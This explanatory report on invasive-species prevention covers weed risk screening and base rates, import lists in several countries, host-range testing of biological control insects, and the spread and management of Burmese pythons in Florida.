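More than three-quarters of the species in Pheloung's test were weeds, but the share is probably much smaller among plants that people want to import. This share, the proportion of candidates that are harmful before screening, is called the base rate. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune (1999) argued in *When to ignore advice* that a low base rate can undermine even an accurate screening system, because a small error rate applied to a very large number of harmless plants means that many are wrongly refused.

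Suppose that importers propose 1,000 plants, of which 20 would become weeds. The test catches 90% of weeds and clears 70% of harmless plants, which are the averages from the regional trials. Counting undecided plants as refused, the results are:

| | Would become weeds | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Accepted | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 6% of the refused plants would have become weeds. Applied to Pheloung's 370 species, the same test would refuse about 257 weeds and 25 non-weeds, so 91% of its refusals would be right. The percentages differ because the mix of weeds and non-weeds is different, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

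Screening reduces the share of future weeds from 1 plant in 50 to 1 in 344 among accepted plants, which makes imports about seven times safer. Nurseries would still be right to complain that most refusals are mistakes.

How bad the problem is depends on the base rate, which is uncertain. Conser and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of the ornamental species introduced to the United States have become invasive. Williams describes a study of plants brought to northern Australia to improve agriculture, in which 13% became listed as weeds. With the same test and 1,000 proposed plants:

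| Future weeds per 1,000 plants | Weeds refused | Harmless plants refused | Harmless plants refused per weed stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 298.5 | 66 |
| 20 | 18 | 294 | 16 |
| 130 | 117 | 261 | 2 |

The usual reply is that the two kinds of mistake differ in cost, since a wrongly refused import loses a nursery some sales, while a missed weed may cost farmers and park managers money for generations. Smith and colleagues accepted that these costs matter and used decision theory to ask when a government should act on the test at all.

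Let b be the base rate, s the share of weeds that the test catches and f the share of harmless plants it wrongly refuses. Let C be the cost of admitting a weed and B the benefit lost by refusing a harmless plant. Refusing the plants that fail the test is worthwhile if the damage avoided exceeds the benefits lost:

s × b × C > f × (1 − b) × B

In the example with 20 weeds, screening is the best policy if a weed costs between about 16 and 343 times what a harmless plant is worth. Below that range, the government would do better to admit everything, because the test rejects 294 harmless plants to keep out 18 weeds (294 ÷ 18 ≈ 16). Above it, refusing all 1,000 plants would be better, because the accepted group contains 686 harmless plants and 2 weeds (686 ÷ 2 = 343).

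Suppose, with invented figures, that a weed does $10 million of damage, 100 times the $100,000 that a harmless new plant is worth. Admitting all 1,000 plants would bring $98 million in benefits and $200 million in damage, a net loss of $102 million. Screening would reduce the benefits to $68.6 million and the damage to $20 million, for a net gain of $48.6 million.

Researchers disagree about whether screening pays in practice. Hulme's 2012 review, *Weed risk assessment*, concludes that screening systems are usually not accurate enough at realistic base rates, even after allowing for costs and benefits. Conser and colleagues set out to reduce wrong refusals but still accept a cautious test at the border, because a missed invader costs far more than a lost import. The Australian department cites a 2007 study by Reuben Keller and colleagues that found a net benefit within a decade.

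The case for screening is stronger, at least for ornamentals. A new garden shrub usually competes with hundreds of others that would sell almost as well, so refusing it loses much less than its total sales. The simple calculation also assigns all weeds the same cost, but the weeds that passed the screening in Pheloung's test were all minor. In the northern Australian study, only 1% of the introduced plants proved useful without also becoming weeds, so refusing many of them would have lost very little.

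Hulme's review also makes a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that even an improved questionnaire may predict weeds no better than simply knowing whether the plant has invaded elsewhere. Lonsdale cites work showing that far fewer questions could be almost as accurate. This is an argument against long questionnaires more than against screening, since refusing plants that have invaded elsewhere is itself screening. But it doesn't settle what to do about species with no record, and one New Zealand government study found new weeds there that had never been weeds anywhere else.

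### Permitted and prohibited lists

The choice of list determines who must produce evidence. New Zealand treats any species that was not in the country immediately before 29 July 1998 as a new organism, and anyone who wants to import one must apply for approval. This covers animals as well as plants. Australia also has a permitted list for live animals. For plants, the importer submits the form and can supply more information about an undecided species, but government staff carry out the assessment. In both countries, the species cannot be imported while a decision is pending.

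Under a prohibited list, a species can be imported until the government lists it, so a delay in listing can let a harmful species in. The main American list for animals comes from the Lacey Act of 1900. The Fish and Wildlife Service can list wild mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish, molluscs and crustaceans as "injurious" if they threaten people, farming, forestry or native wildlife. The Service has to assemble the evidence, normally publishes a proposal, and considers public comments before it makes a final rule. Importing a listed animal then requires a permit, which the Service can issue for purposes such as research and zoos.

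This part of the act does not cover plants or insects, which come under other laws. It also restricts movement within the country less than Congress may have intended. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that it does not stop people from moving listed animals between the 49 continental states, so people can still move a species already in the country unless a state forbids it.

In the European Union, Regulation 1143/2014 sets up a list of "invasive alien species of Union concern". The European Commission or a member state can propose a species, but must provide a risk assessment showing that the species could establish and spread in the EU, would probably do significant harm to nature, and requires EU-wide action. A scientific forum reviews the assessment and a committee of member states votes. Once a species is on the list, nobody may import, keep, breed, transport, sell or release it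 without a permit or exemption. Member states must also watch for it, try to eradicate it if it newly appears, and manage it where it is widespread.

The first EU list, in 2016, had 37 species. A 2025 update added 26, bringing the total to 114. According to estimates in the regulation's preamble, about 12,000 alien species live in the wild in Europe, and 10–15% of them, or roughly 1,200 to 1,800, are invasive. The American list covers several hundred species, partly because the Service can list whole groups. In January 2016 it listed 201 salamander species at once because they could carry a fungus that kills native salamanders.

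| | Type of list | What happens to a species nobody has assessed | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (plants) | Permitted | It stays out | Importer applies, government assesses |
| New Zealand | Permitted | It stays out | Applicant |
| United States (injurious wildlife) | Prohibited | It may enter unless another law bans it | Fish and Wildlife Service |
| European Union | Prohibited | It may enter unless another law bans it | Commission or member state |

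The time it takes to list a species varies widely. The Fish and Wildlife Service received a petition about the Burmese python in 2006 and listed it in 2012, when it was already breeding in the Everglades. But the Service listed ten freshwater fish and a crayfish in September 2016, only 11 months after proposing to do so. In Europe, the northern snakehead was among the top eight species in the 2015 horizon scan and joined the Union list in 2022.

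Governments often add a species to a prohibited list only after it has invaded. The original Lacey Act prohibited imports of the house sparrow and the starling when both were already breeding in the United States. Congress added the zebra mussel in 1990, two years after its discovery in the Great Lakes. The first EU list included the raccoon, the coypu and the grey squirrel, all of which had lived wild in parts of Europe for decades. The EU added the red imported fire ant in 2022, after it had become established in Sicily.

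Regulators can prohibit a species before it arrives. Of the 11 freshwater species that the Service listed in 2016, only the zander had a wild population in the United States, in a single lake in North Dakota. The EU regulation gives priority to species that are still absent or at an early stage of invasion, as well as to established ones that do the most damage. But officials who must prove harm can do so most easily for a species that is already causing it nearby, so prohibited lists tend to favour species that have already arrived. Listing these species late can still slow their spread to new regions.

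A permitted list can also miss the threat from species that are already inside the country. When Australia revised its seed list, it kept plants that were present and not under official control. The department says its international obligations required this, since trade rules do not let a country ban an import as a threat while doing nothing about the same species at home. Some of those plants may be in the long lag before they spread, and a questionnaire for new arrivals does not address them.

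Some rules are a compromise between the two systems. Since 2011 the US Department of Agriculture has been able to classify a plant as "not authorized pending pest risk analysis", which bars its import until the department has completed an analysis. This has the same effect as a permitted list for these plants, but the department must first identify them as possible threats, so overlooked species still get in.

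Many countries may have no formal screening for plants. In *A global census of weed risk assessment standards*, Pfadenhauer, Kesler and colleagues (2025) looked for officially adopted weed assessments in 240 countries and territories and found that 81 of them use one of 20 systems. The search probably missed some systems that were not available in English, and only four of the remaining countries and territories confirmed that they had none. The existing systems rarely consider climate change, so they can approve a plant based on a climate that the country will soon no longer have.

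### What traders and gardeners object to

Gardeners like new plants, and nurseries make money by supplying them. Conser and colleagues report that the number of cultivated varieties on sale in North America rose from 29,000 in 1987 to 105,000 in 2008. Of more than 50,000 ornamental species introduced to the United States, at most about 1% have become invasive. From the trade's point of view, a permitted list puts the other 99% under unfair suspicion, and screening by questionnaire adds to the problem because it clears as few as 21% of harmless plants in some tests.

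Some screening questions are unfair to new plants. Most systems include questions about environmental damage, which assessors usually cannot answer for an ornamental that has never escaped. The Australian system scores unanswered questions as zero, so two or three points from ordinary garden traits can leave a plant undecided until somebody pays for the research that would clear it. A large seed company may be able to afford that research, but a small nursery or a collector of rare alpines probably cannot.

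A national ban on a plant that would spread only in the subtropics also stops gardeners in cold regions from growing it. Assessors usually judge whole species, although they sometimes consider a single variety or hybrid, so a breeder who has produced a sterile form of a weedy shrub may have to argue for an exception. The questionnaire does not take a plant's usefulness into account. Williams counts this as an advantage because it keeps enthusiasm for a crop from influencing the score, but recommends a separate cost-benefit analysis before a final decision on useful plants.

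These are good reasons to make screening more precise. The 19-question tool came out of a project that included the nursery industry, and assessors can use it for a single region. If 20 of 1,000 proposed plants would become weeds, the tool, at its reported error rates, would refuse about 19 of them and 29 of the 980 harmless plants. That is a tenth as many wrong refusals as in the earlier example. However, the test included only 36 harmless plants, so the true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be as high as 15%, or 147 of the 980.

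The objections are a weaker argument for going back to prohibited lists. A nursery earns money from a new plant straight away, whereas the cost of an invasion comes later and falls mostly on other people. Conser and colleagues designed their tool for voluntary use by growers, who could screen plants before spending money on propagating and advertising them. A voluntary scheme avoids the delays of a government assessment, but a grower who ignores it can still sell the plant, and one seller may be enough to start an invasion.

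Traders also want time to adjust before a ban takes effect. When the EU listed water lettuce, a floating pond plant, in 2022, it delayed the restrictions until August 2024. The delay gave growers two years to sell their stock and switch to other plants, but it also let people keep legally buying water lettuce and putting it in their ponds.

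## Testing insects and other organisms before releasing them for pest control

Even governments that screen imports strictly bring in a few alien species in order to set them free. An invasive plant or insect often thrives partly because its natural enemies stayed behind. Classical biological control means finding one of those enemies in the pest's home range and releasing it where the pest has invaded. Practitioners call the released organism an agent. By 2008 they had released 457 species of agent against weeds alone, as Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) report in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*

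A biological control agent that establishes itself keeps feeding, breeding and spreading at no further cost. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, cite an estimate that the main American programmes against weeds saved over $180 million a year, mostly in herbicide. But a successful agent usually soon becomes too numerous to eradicate, so agencies have to judge its safety before the first release.

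### How researchers test an insect that eats weeds

The main danger of releasing an insect to control a weed is that it will also eat crops or native plants. Researchers can't test every plant in a country, so they choose a sample by a method that A. J. Wapshere set out in 1974. They start with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones, because specialised insects recognise their food by chemistry and other traits that related plants tend to share. They usually add some crops and some plants that grow alongside the weed. Hinz and colleagues collected cases of biocontrol agents attacking the wrong plant, and in 76% of them the plant belonged to the same family as the weed, which supports the method.

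A recent example is the weevil proposed for controlling garlic mustard, a European herb that takes over forest floors in North America. The weevil is about 3 to 4 millimetres long, and its larvae tunnel through the plant's leaf stalks and root crown. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which regulates such releases, reports in *Environmental release of Ceutorhynchus scrobicollis* (2025) that researchers tested the weevil on 116 kinds of plant. Of these, 85 belonged to the cabbage family, like garlic mustard, and 31 came from 22 other families.

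In a no-choice test, researchers shut the insect in with a single kind of plant. In these tests, female weevils laid eggs on nearly half of the plants from the cabbage family. Researchers then tested larvae on 50 of them, and the larvae completed their development on only five. These included watercress, one native American plant and a savoy cabbage, from which a single adult emerged.

No-choice tests tend to overstate the danger, because a weevil in a container with a cut leaf cannot leave for another habitat or wait for a better plant. But laboratory tests can also miss a danger. Sunflowers in India seemed safe from a leaf beetle until it began feeding on them in the field, where pollen from the target weed had landed on their leaves.

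In a choice test, the insect is caged with the weed and at least one other plant. The weevils left both the cabbage and the native plant alone when garlic mustard was available. These tests can understate the danger, because an insect in the field may be active when the weed has no food for it. Researchers used only choice tests on a seed beetle intended for Scotch broom, and after its release it attacked tree lucerne, a fodder shrub. Hinz and colleagues therefore recommend no-choice tests, especially for insects that eat seeds, because seeds are available for only a short time.

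In an open-field test, researchers set out plants in an uncaged plot, usually in the insect's home range, and see which ones it finds. *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* covers all three kinds of test for a moth proposed for use against ox-eye daisy. In no-choice tests, larvae developed at least partly on 11 of 74 other plants. Researchers offered ten of those 11 to moths that could choose among plants, and the moths laid eggs on five in cages but on only two in the open.

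Open-field tests are the most realistic, but the weed is normally growing in the plot too, so they can share the weakness of choice tests. Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non target impacts* notes that insects tend to attack more kinds of plant during population outbreaks. A successful agent is likely to have outbreaks after its release, and a plot with ordinary numbers of insects may not reveal which additional plants it would then attack.

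Researchers also survey what the insect eats in its native range. Australia released a sap-sucking bug in 1995 to control lantana, a thorny shrub, but the bug also attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree. More thorough surveys in Mexico later found the bug living on fiddlewood there. But such surveys can't cover plants that grow only in the invaded country.

Researchers do much of the testing on those plants in quarantine, in a building the insects cannot escape. Quarantine also gives the researchers time to confirm the insects' species and rid them of parasites and diseases. The IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (ISPM 3, 2017) advises rearing at least one generation there, particularly when the insects come from the wild. The test results apply only to the population tested. New Zealand tested one population of a moth for use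 against gorse but released a mixture of two, and the moths attacked plants that had appeared safe in the tests.

Endangered plants are especially hard to include in these tests because their seeds are scarce. Researchers testing the garlic mustard weevil often had to use a close relative of the endangered plant. In *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants*, researchers instead exposed a weevil species to the scents of rare plants, and the females preferred clean air.

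### What went wrong in earlier releases

In 1935 Queensland's sugar researchers imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young to eat beetles damaging sugar cane. They had not studied how the toads would affect Australian wildlife. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned against the plan, and the federal government halted releases for some months before letting them resume in 1936.

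The toads did little to control the beetles, whose adults feed high on the cane and whose grubs live underground. But cane toads eat almost any animal small enough to swallow, as even a simple feeding test would have shown, and their poison kills many of the native predators that bite them, such as quolls and monitor lizards. They have since spread across northern Australia into Western Australia.

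*Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil whose larvae eat thistle seeds, passed its tests, and officials released it in the United States in 1969 against musk thistle, a pasture weed. The tests had shown that crops were safe, the main concern of officials and ranchers at the time. European records already showed that the weevil could develop on several genera of thistle, but researchers tested only one thistle from the main native American genus, and checked only whether adults would feed on it.

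The weevil now attacks native thistles. One of them, Platte thistle, has declined in places, and so have native flies that depend on thistle seeds. Population models also predict that the weevil will bring the already threatened Pitcher's thistle closer to extinction. Testers today would include many more native thistles, but testing can still protect only the plants they choose to include.

Some agents have done their worst damage in a country that never released them. The cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* became famous for clearing prickly pear from Australia, where cacti are alien. In 1957, several Caribbean islands released it against native cacti that farmers regarded as weeds. The moth later reached Florida, either by itself or on nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus.

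### How often agents have harmed other plants

Two reviews have counted cases of harm caused by organisms released to control weeds, and their totals differ mainly because they define harm differently. Suckling and Sforza covered 512 agents released up to May 2012, 43 of which had attacked plants other than their targets. They graded 140 cases on a five-step scale from minimal to massive and classed harm as significant if it reached at least the middle step, where a plant's reproduction suffers across a whole population. Only 11 cases reached that level, all caused by four agents (0.8% of those released): the cactus moth, *Rhinocyllus* and two other thistle weevils.

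Hinz and colleagues found that 60 of 457 agents (13%) had attacked a native or useful plant in the field, counting even brief attacks. They divided these attacks into 132 cases. In 14% of cases, insects that had eaten all of the weed fed on unrelated plants nearby for a few days or weeks. In another 44%, the insects spread to relatives of the weed but could not maintain a population on them. The most worrying cases (33%) were sustained attacks, in which the agent could live on the other plant indefinitely. The remaining cases were unclear.

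| Period of release | Agents that attacked other plants | Releases that led to an attack | Agents that made sustained attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1960 | 18.2% | 14.8% | 12% |
| 1991–2008 | 9.9% | 5.3% | 1% |

Before 1960, researchers tested agents only on crops or did not test them, and they did not routinely include native plants from the country of release until about 1990. Better testing probably explains much of the improvement, although stricter regulators may also have refused more agents. Recent agents have had less time to cause noticeable damage.

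Both reviews give the harmful agents as a share of all agents released, including those that died out and could not have harmed anything for long. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that 61% of weed agents establish. At that rate, about 312 of their 512 agents established, and counting only these raises the share that caused significant harm from 0.8% to about 1.3%, which is still low.

The tests have a good record, though perhaps not quite as good as the published count suggests. Hinz and colleagues found only four cases in which researchers had tested a plant, declared it safe and were wrong. Their count leaves out *Larinus planus*, one of the thistle weevils that did significant harm. Canadian researchers tested it on five native thistles and concluded that attacks were unlikely, and Canada released it in 1990. It then attacked several native thistles. The review classes such attacks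 as predictable because the weevil was known to use several kinds of thistle in Europe, but the tests still misled the officials who relied on them.

A more serious objection is that few people look for damage after a release. New Zealand probably checks most thoroughly. Eight of the 50 agents released there (16%) are known to have attacked plants other than their targets, but researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and among those the figure is 24%. Both reviews argue that somebody would have noticed a native plant in serious decline. That is plausible in New Zealand or the United States, but less so in African and Pacific countries with few botanists.

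Indirect effects, which Hinz and colleagues left out, are even easier to miss. For example, flies released to control knapweed in North America became food for deer mice, whose numbers rose.

In 2019 Kayri Havens and colleagues called for biological control to be less frequent, better regulated and better monitored. Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019) replied in *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)* that all the examples of damage came from first-generation programmes. This is a fair answer to the call for fewer releases, but monitoring is still needed to be sure how well the newer programmes have done.

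The two reviews also cover only agents used against weeds, so they are weak evidence about predators and parasitic wasps. According to *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*, researchers later adapted tests from the work on weeds, after some of these predators and wasps had harmed native insects.

### Who approves a release

ISPM 3 starts from the premise that a biological control agent may itself be a pest. It advises each country to put one authority in charge and to complete a pest risk analysis before release at the latest. The importer should provide evidence of which species the agent attacks, and is encouraged to include a plan in case it behaves unexpectedly. The standard also encourages authorities to tell neighbouring countries about releases that might affect them, which might have helped Florida. The standard is weaker on monitoring. It says authorities should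 encourage monitoring of the effects on the pest and on other species, and may do it themselves, but it does not require monitoring.

In New Zealand, the Environmental Protection Authority decides whether to allow the release of a new organism under the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996. It must refuse an organism that is likely to significantly displace native species or seriously damage their habitats, whatever the benefits. If the organism meets these minimum standards, the authority weighs benefits against risks, and the public can comment before it decides.

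Australia requires approval under both its biosecurity law and its main environmental law. The agriculture department assesses the test results and invites comments on a draft risk analysis, and the environment minister must add the species to the list of permitted live imports. A third law, the Biological Control Act 1984, covers disputes over whether a plant is a pest. In 1980, beekeepers and graziers who valued the weed Paterson's curse won a court order that stopped scientists from releasing insects against it. The act lets the government settle such disputes after a public process and protects approved releases from lawsuits.

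The United States has no dedicated law of this kind. APHIS issues permits under the Plant Protection Act of 2000, after a technical advisory group has reviewed the test results. APHIS must also assess the environmental effects and consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species. Even after a favourable decision, it consults the affected states on each permit application.

### Refusing or delaying a useful agent

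When regulators refuse a safe biological control agent, the mistake is easy to overlook because the weed keeps spreading and nobody can identify the damage the agent would have prevented. EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises a 2018 analysis in which 65.7% of the weeds targeted worldwide came under some degree of control. A refusal therefore often means giving up a good chance of controlling the weed at least partly.

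Regulators who relied on no-choice tests alone would refuse many safe insects. In the 1990s South African researchers wanted to release a leaf beetle against silverleaf nightshade, but in the laboratory it also developed on aubergines and several native plants. They argued that the beetle had never been a pest of aubergines in its home range, and the release went ahead. The beetle now heavily damages the weed, and Hinz and colleagues know of only one attack on another plant, in a private aubergine patch.

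The garlic mustard weevil shows how long a decision can take. Researchers began the programme in 1998 and started petitioning for releases in 2008. The advisory group asked for more tests and later recommended the weevil, but consultation with the Fish and Wildlife Service then raised further questions. Canada approved the weevil in June 2018. APHIS published its environmental assessment in July 2025 and has since agreed to issue permits.

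Some of the extra work addressed real uncertainties. For example, larvae had developed on wild watercress in dry soil, so researchers tested commercial varieties in both wet and dry soil, and no weevils emerged. The United States also has many endangered plants in the cabbage family, and regulators can reverse a refusal but not a mistaken release.

But waiting has permanent effects too, because garlic mustard had reached 37 states by 2015 and its seeds can survive in the soil for at least five years. Refusing permits might not have kept the weevil out of the United States, because Canada has released it in Ontario and the climate around the Great Lakes closely matches that of Berlin, where the tested weevils came from. Seven years after Canada approved the weevil, APHIS proposed issuing permits with no special conditions.

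How much was lost in those years depends on how well the weevil works, which is still uncertain. *Perspectives on Garlic Mustard (Alliaria petiolata) Biocontrol in the Midwest* gives an estimate of 80% control. MITPPC's *Biological control of garlic mustard in Minnesota* describes plans for the state's first releases, in which researchers will measure whether native plants recover.

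## Preventing pet and garden species from being released

Pet owners and gardeners usually release alien species by accident or because they no longer want an animal. Most of these species entered the country legally, and they make up much of the escape category, the largest of the six pathway categories. They are released without any tests, whereas the garlic mustard weevil went through more than twenty years of tests and reviews before American regulators approved its release.

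### How pets and garden plants get loose

American importers brought in more than 1.9 million live constrictor snakes between 1999 and 2010, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious Wildlife Species; Listing Three Python Species and One Anaconda Species* (2012). These included Burmese pythons, which come from southern Asia. A hatchling about half a metre long cost as little as $25, but it could reach 2 metres within a year, eventually exceed 6 metres and 90 kilograms, and live for over 25 years. Some owners release snakes they can no longer house or feed, and others keep them in cages too weak to prevent escape. Breeders and dealers often hold many juveniles, so a single accident can release a large number at once.

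The live animal trade brought in 80% of the more than 500 nonnative species (not just reptiles) reported in Florida, according to a state wildlife commission figure cited by Edible South Florida, a regional food magazine.

Garden plants can spread without the gardener doing anything, because wind, water and birds carry their seeds. *Alien plants of Europe* counts about 6,250 kinds of alien plant and finds that escape is the main pathway and that ornamentals are the most common escapees. *Explaining naturalization and invasiveness* examines the catalogues of 19th-century nurseries in Québec. Of 684 ornamentals sold for growing outdoors, 188 (27%) have naturalised, meaning they have established in the wild.

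*An Extensive Alien Plant Inventory from the Inhabited Areas of Galapagos* reports that only 14% of ornamentals have naturalised in the inhabited parts of the Galápagos, although escapes from all kinds of cultivation make up 52% of the 264 naturalised species there. The Québec plants may have naturalised more often because they have had over a century to escape, and because nurseries presumably chose plants that could survive the local winter. Most naturalised plants do little harm. But *Will climate change increase hybridization risk between potential plant invaders* reports that gardeners in Europe grow more than 16,000 ornamental species. Border controls can do nothing about the alien ones already there.

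### How the Burmese python reached the Everglades

The best-documented case of a pet becoming an invader is the Burmese python in southern Florida. Guzy, Falk and colleagues (2023) give import figures in *Burmese pythons in Florida*, a synthesis led by the US Geological Survey. The figures come from international trade records, which they consider the best available but unreliable. Importers declared about 127,000 live Burmese pythons between the late 1970s and 1994, and about 160,000 more from Vietnam alone between 1994 and 2011. Americans were also breeding them. In 1993, the US exported 591 Burmese pythons and imported only 139.

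In 1979 someone found a dead adult python on the highway along the northern edge of Everglades National Park. Park staff reported more pythons in the 1980s, but nobody has been able to find records of those sightings. The first two confirmed inside the park, an adult and a hatchling, turned up in December 1995, and by 2000 the count had reached 11. That year scientists recognised a breeding population, because snakes of several sizes had been appearing in several places for years. Until then people had assumed that each python was a separate escape.

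According to a popular story, Hurricane Andrew set the pythons loose in 1992 when it wrecked a breeder's premises. In 2011 John Willson and colleagues tested this with population growth models. They found that a population founded after 1990 would have needed 100 to 1,000 founders, or an unrealistically high survival rate among the young, to match later captures. The wrecked premises might have supplied that many snakes, so these results alone don't rule out the hurricane as the source.

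The locations are stronger evidence against it. Eight of the 11 early pythons came from the southwestern part of the park, around Flamingo and West Lake, and Willson's team judged that the pattern of captures did not fit a mass escape from breeders. They concluded that the population most likely began with a small number of pets released near Flamingo before 1985. Its low genetic diversity fits this account, although hatchlings from a single breeder would also be closely related. The hurricane may still have added snakes to an existing population.

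Owners or breeders may also have started a second python population on Florida's west coast. Between 2012 and 2018, people there caught pythons with a maze-like pattern that breeders had introduced to the pet trade in 1989. Nobody has recorded this pattern in the southeast.

### How late the rules came

A Florida water agency asked the Fish and Wildlife Service in June 2006 to list the Burmese python as injurious, which would ban its import. The Service asked the public for information in 2008, proposed listing nine giant snakes in 2010, and listed four of them, including the Burmese python, in January 2012. It added four more in 2015. Neither rule included the boa constrictor, even though the US Geological Survey had rated it a higher risk than the four snakes added in 2015.

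| Rule on Burmese pythons | Year | Years after scientists recognised a breeding population (2000) | Years after the likely first release (before 1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida requires owners to have a licence | 2008 | 8 | Over 23 |
| Florida moves the species to a stricter category | 2010 | 10 | Over 25 |
| Federal listing bans imports | 2012 | 12 | Over 27 |
| Florida moves the species to its prohibited list | 2021 | 21 | Over 36 |

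The Service admitted in 2012 that the python might not have become so invasive if it had been listed before it established. But if Willson's team is right, the ban would have had to come before 1985. At that time, the only confirmed evidence from the area was a 1912 report and one dead snake on a highway. Officials who need proof of harm could hardly have banned the species on that evidence. A permitted list might have kept the python out if assessors had been willing to refuse a popular pet because of its biology.

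The listing also forbade less than the Service had thought. The United States Association of Reptile Keepers, a trade group, sued in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in April 2017. The Lacey Act bans shipments of listed animals "between" the continental United States, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and certain other places. The government argued that this also covered shipments from one mainland state to another. In *United States Association of Reptile Keepers, Inc. v. Zinke*, Judge Srinivasan (2017) rejected this reading, comparing the law to a notice cancelling flights between California cities and New York, which would not affect flights within California.

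The ruling applies to every species on the list, including the zebra mussel. Imports remain illegal, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Implementation of the D.C. Circuit Court Decision* warns that the ruling significantly reduces the government's ability to stop these animals spreading on the mainland. A separate part of the Lacey Act still makes it a federal offence to trade an animal across state lines if this breaks a state's law, so protection depends heavily on whether a state has such a law.

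### What happened to the mammals

*Severe mammal declines coincide with proliferation of invasive Burmese pythons* (Dorcas, Willson and colleagues, 2012) compared counts of mammals on roads in Everglades National Park before and after pythons became common. Observers counted every mammal they saw, alive or dead, while driving 6,599 km over 51 nights in 1996–97 and 56,971 km over 313 nights between 2003 and 2011. Sightings per kilometre fell by 99.3% for raccoons, 98.9% for opossums, 94.1% for deer and 87.5% for bobcats. The later surveys found no rabbits or foxes.

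The team also surveyed areas that pythons had reached more recently, where sighting rates for several species generally fell between the park's old and new rates. At two sites beyond the pythons' range, raccoons and opossums were about as common as they had once been in the park.

The "before" figures come from a single year, and road counts measure sightings, not population sizes. Researchers drove only 817 km at the comparison sites beyond the pythons' range. Deer were scarce there too, so something else may have contributed to their decline. As Dorcas and colleagues acknowledge, the study shows that mammals declined where and when pythons spread, but not that pythons caused the decline.

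Later studies provide much stronger evidence that pythons caused the mammal declines. In an experiment published in 2015, Robert McCleery and colleagues released marsh rabbits with tracking collars at sites with and without pythons. Pythons caused 77% of the rabbit deaths in the park within 11 months, but none at the comparison sites. Another team found that distance from the centre of the python invasion better explained where rabbits survived than habitat quality, water flow or contamination did. Guzy and colleagues conclude that pythons are responsible for the declines in several mammals.

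### Why hunters cannot remove them all

Burmese pythons are well camouflaged and spend much of their time motionless in vegetation, underground or under water. Researchers estimated that a single survey along one canal had at most a 1.5% chance of finding any particular snake. In another study, people searching a 31-by-25-metre enclosure for ten pythons carrying radio transmitters had less than a 1% chance of spotting any particular snake.

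The formula for establishment also works for detection, with p as the chance that a survey finds any particular snake. If p is 1%, a survey has a 63% chance of finding at least one python where there are 100, but only a 10% chance where there are ten. A new population can therefore go unnoticed while it is small enough to eradicate. Even after people discover the pythons, they would need 69 surveys to have a 50% chance of finding a particular snake.

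Most of the land is also hard to search. Hunters mainly drive along roads and levees, but about 97% of the park's habitable land is more than a kilometre from a road. Researchers using traps baited with live rats caught only three pythons in 6,053 trap-nights. Water samples can reveal python DNA, but they don't show where the snake is.

By the end of 2021, people had removed at least 13,746 pythons from southern Florida. One state programme paid about $298 per snake, but roughly two-thirds of the pythons its contractors measured were probably too young to breed. Researchers find breeding females by fitting adult pythons with radio transmitters and following them to their mates, which costs about $1,800 to $11,000 per snake removed.

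The Conservancy of Southwest Florida, a nonprofit that uses this method, removed a record 177 pythons weighing about 8,000 pounds in its 2025–26 season (Paul, 2026, *8,000 pounds of invasive snakes removed from Florida*). The females carried an average of 70 eggs (Action News Jax, 2026, *Conservancy group removes over 8,000 pounds of invasive pythons from Florida county*).

Florida also holds a public python-hunting contest. Participants removed 280 pythons in ten days in July 2026 (Welborn (2026), in *2026 Florida Python Challenge Participants Remove 280 Pythons*). One of the 907 participants caught 96 snakes (Colon (2026), in *Florida Python Challenge 2026 Sees Record-Breaking Capture by Tampa Resident*), so at least 700 people caught nothing. On average, four of the Conservancy's females would have carried as many eggs as there were snakes removed in the contest, though most hatchlings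 would probably not survive to breed.

Nobody knows whether these efforts are reducing the python population. One estimate, extrapolated from road surveys, was about 8,000 in the national park in 2017, but Guzy and colleagues consider no estimate for the whole region reliable. A record catch could result from more snakes or from more hunting. Removing some pythons may also leave more prey for the rest, which would help them survive and breed.

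### Rules and advice for owners and sellers

Because removal works poorly, it is important to keep owners and sellers from releasing animals and plants. Governments and trade groups can try to do this in several ways.

| Measure | When it acts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Before arrival | Species already bred or grown in the country |
| Permits and tags | While someone keeps the animal | Owners who never register |
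| Amnesty for unwanted pets | When an owner gives up | Accidental escapes |
| Plant-industry code | At sale | Sellers who ignore it, and plants already in gardens |
| Public campaign | Before purchase and disposal | People who ignore the advice |

An import ban is the easiest measure to enforce. Commercial imports of Burmese pythons stopped when the federal listing took effect in March 2012. By then the species was already established in Florida, and breeders elsewhere in the country could still supply buyers.

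The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's 2021 *Rules for Invasive Nonnative Reptiles* cover 16 species, including the Burmese python, the green iguana and tegus, which are large South American lizards. People can no longer acquire these species as pets, but those who already had one could keep it if they obtained a free permit and had the animal microchipped. The chip can be used to trace a captured animal to its owner, which may discourage dumping. It could also help officials distinguish recently escaped pythons from wild-born ones at the northern edge of the python's range, where the two are hard to tell apart.

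A sudden ban could lead owners to release their animals. The free permits reduce that risk, and the state's Exotic Pet Amnesty Program reduces it further by finding new homes for unwanted pets. But only permit holders may take in a prohibited species, so a stricter ban leaves fewer homes for surrendered animals. The number of surrenders is a poor measure of the program's success, because some owners would otherwise have kept or sold their animals.

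Nurseries that follow plant-industry codes stop selling known invaders, label risky plants and offer substitutes. Public campaigns discourage people from dumping pond plants or freeing their pets. Both measures can address species already in the country, but they are voluntary. As with cuts in arrivals on other pathways, persuading half of owners not to release their pets helps much more with a rare pet than with one that people release by the thousand.

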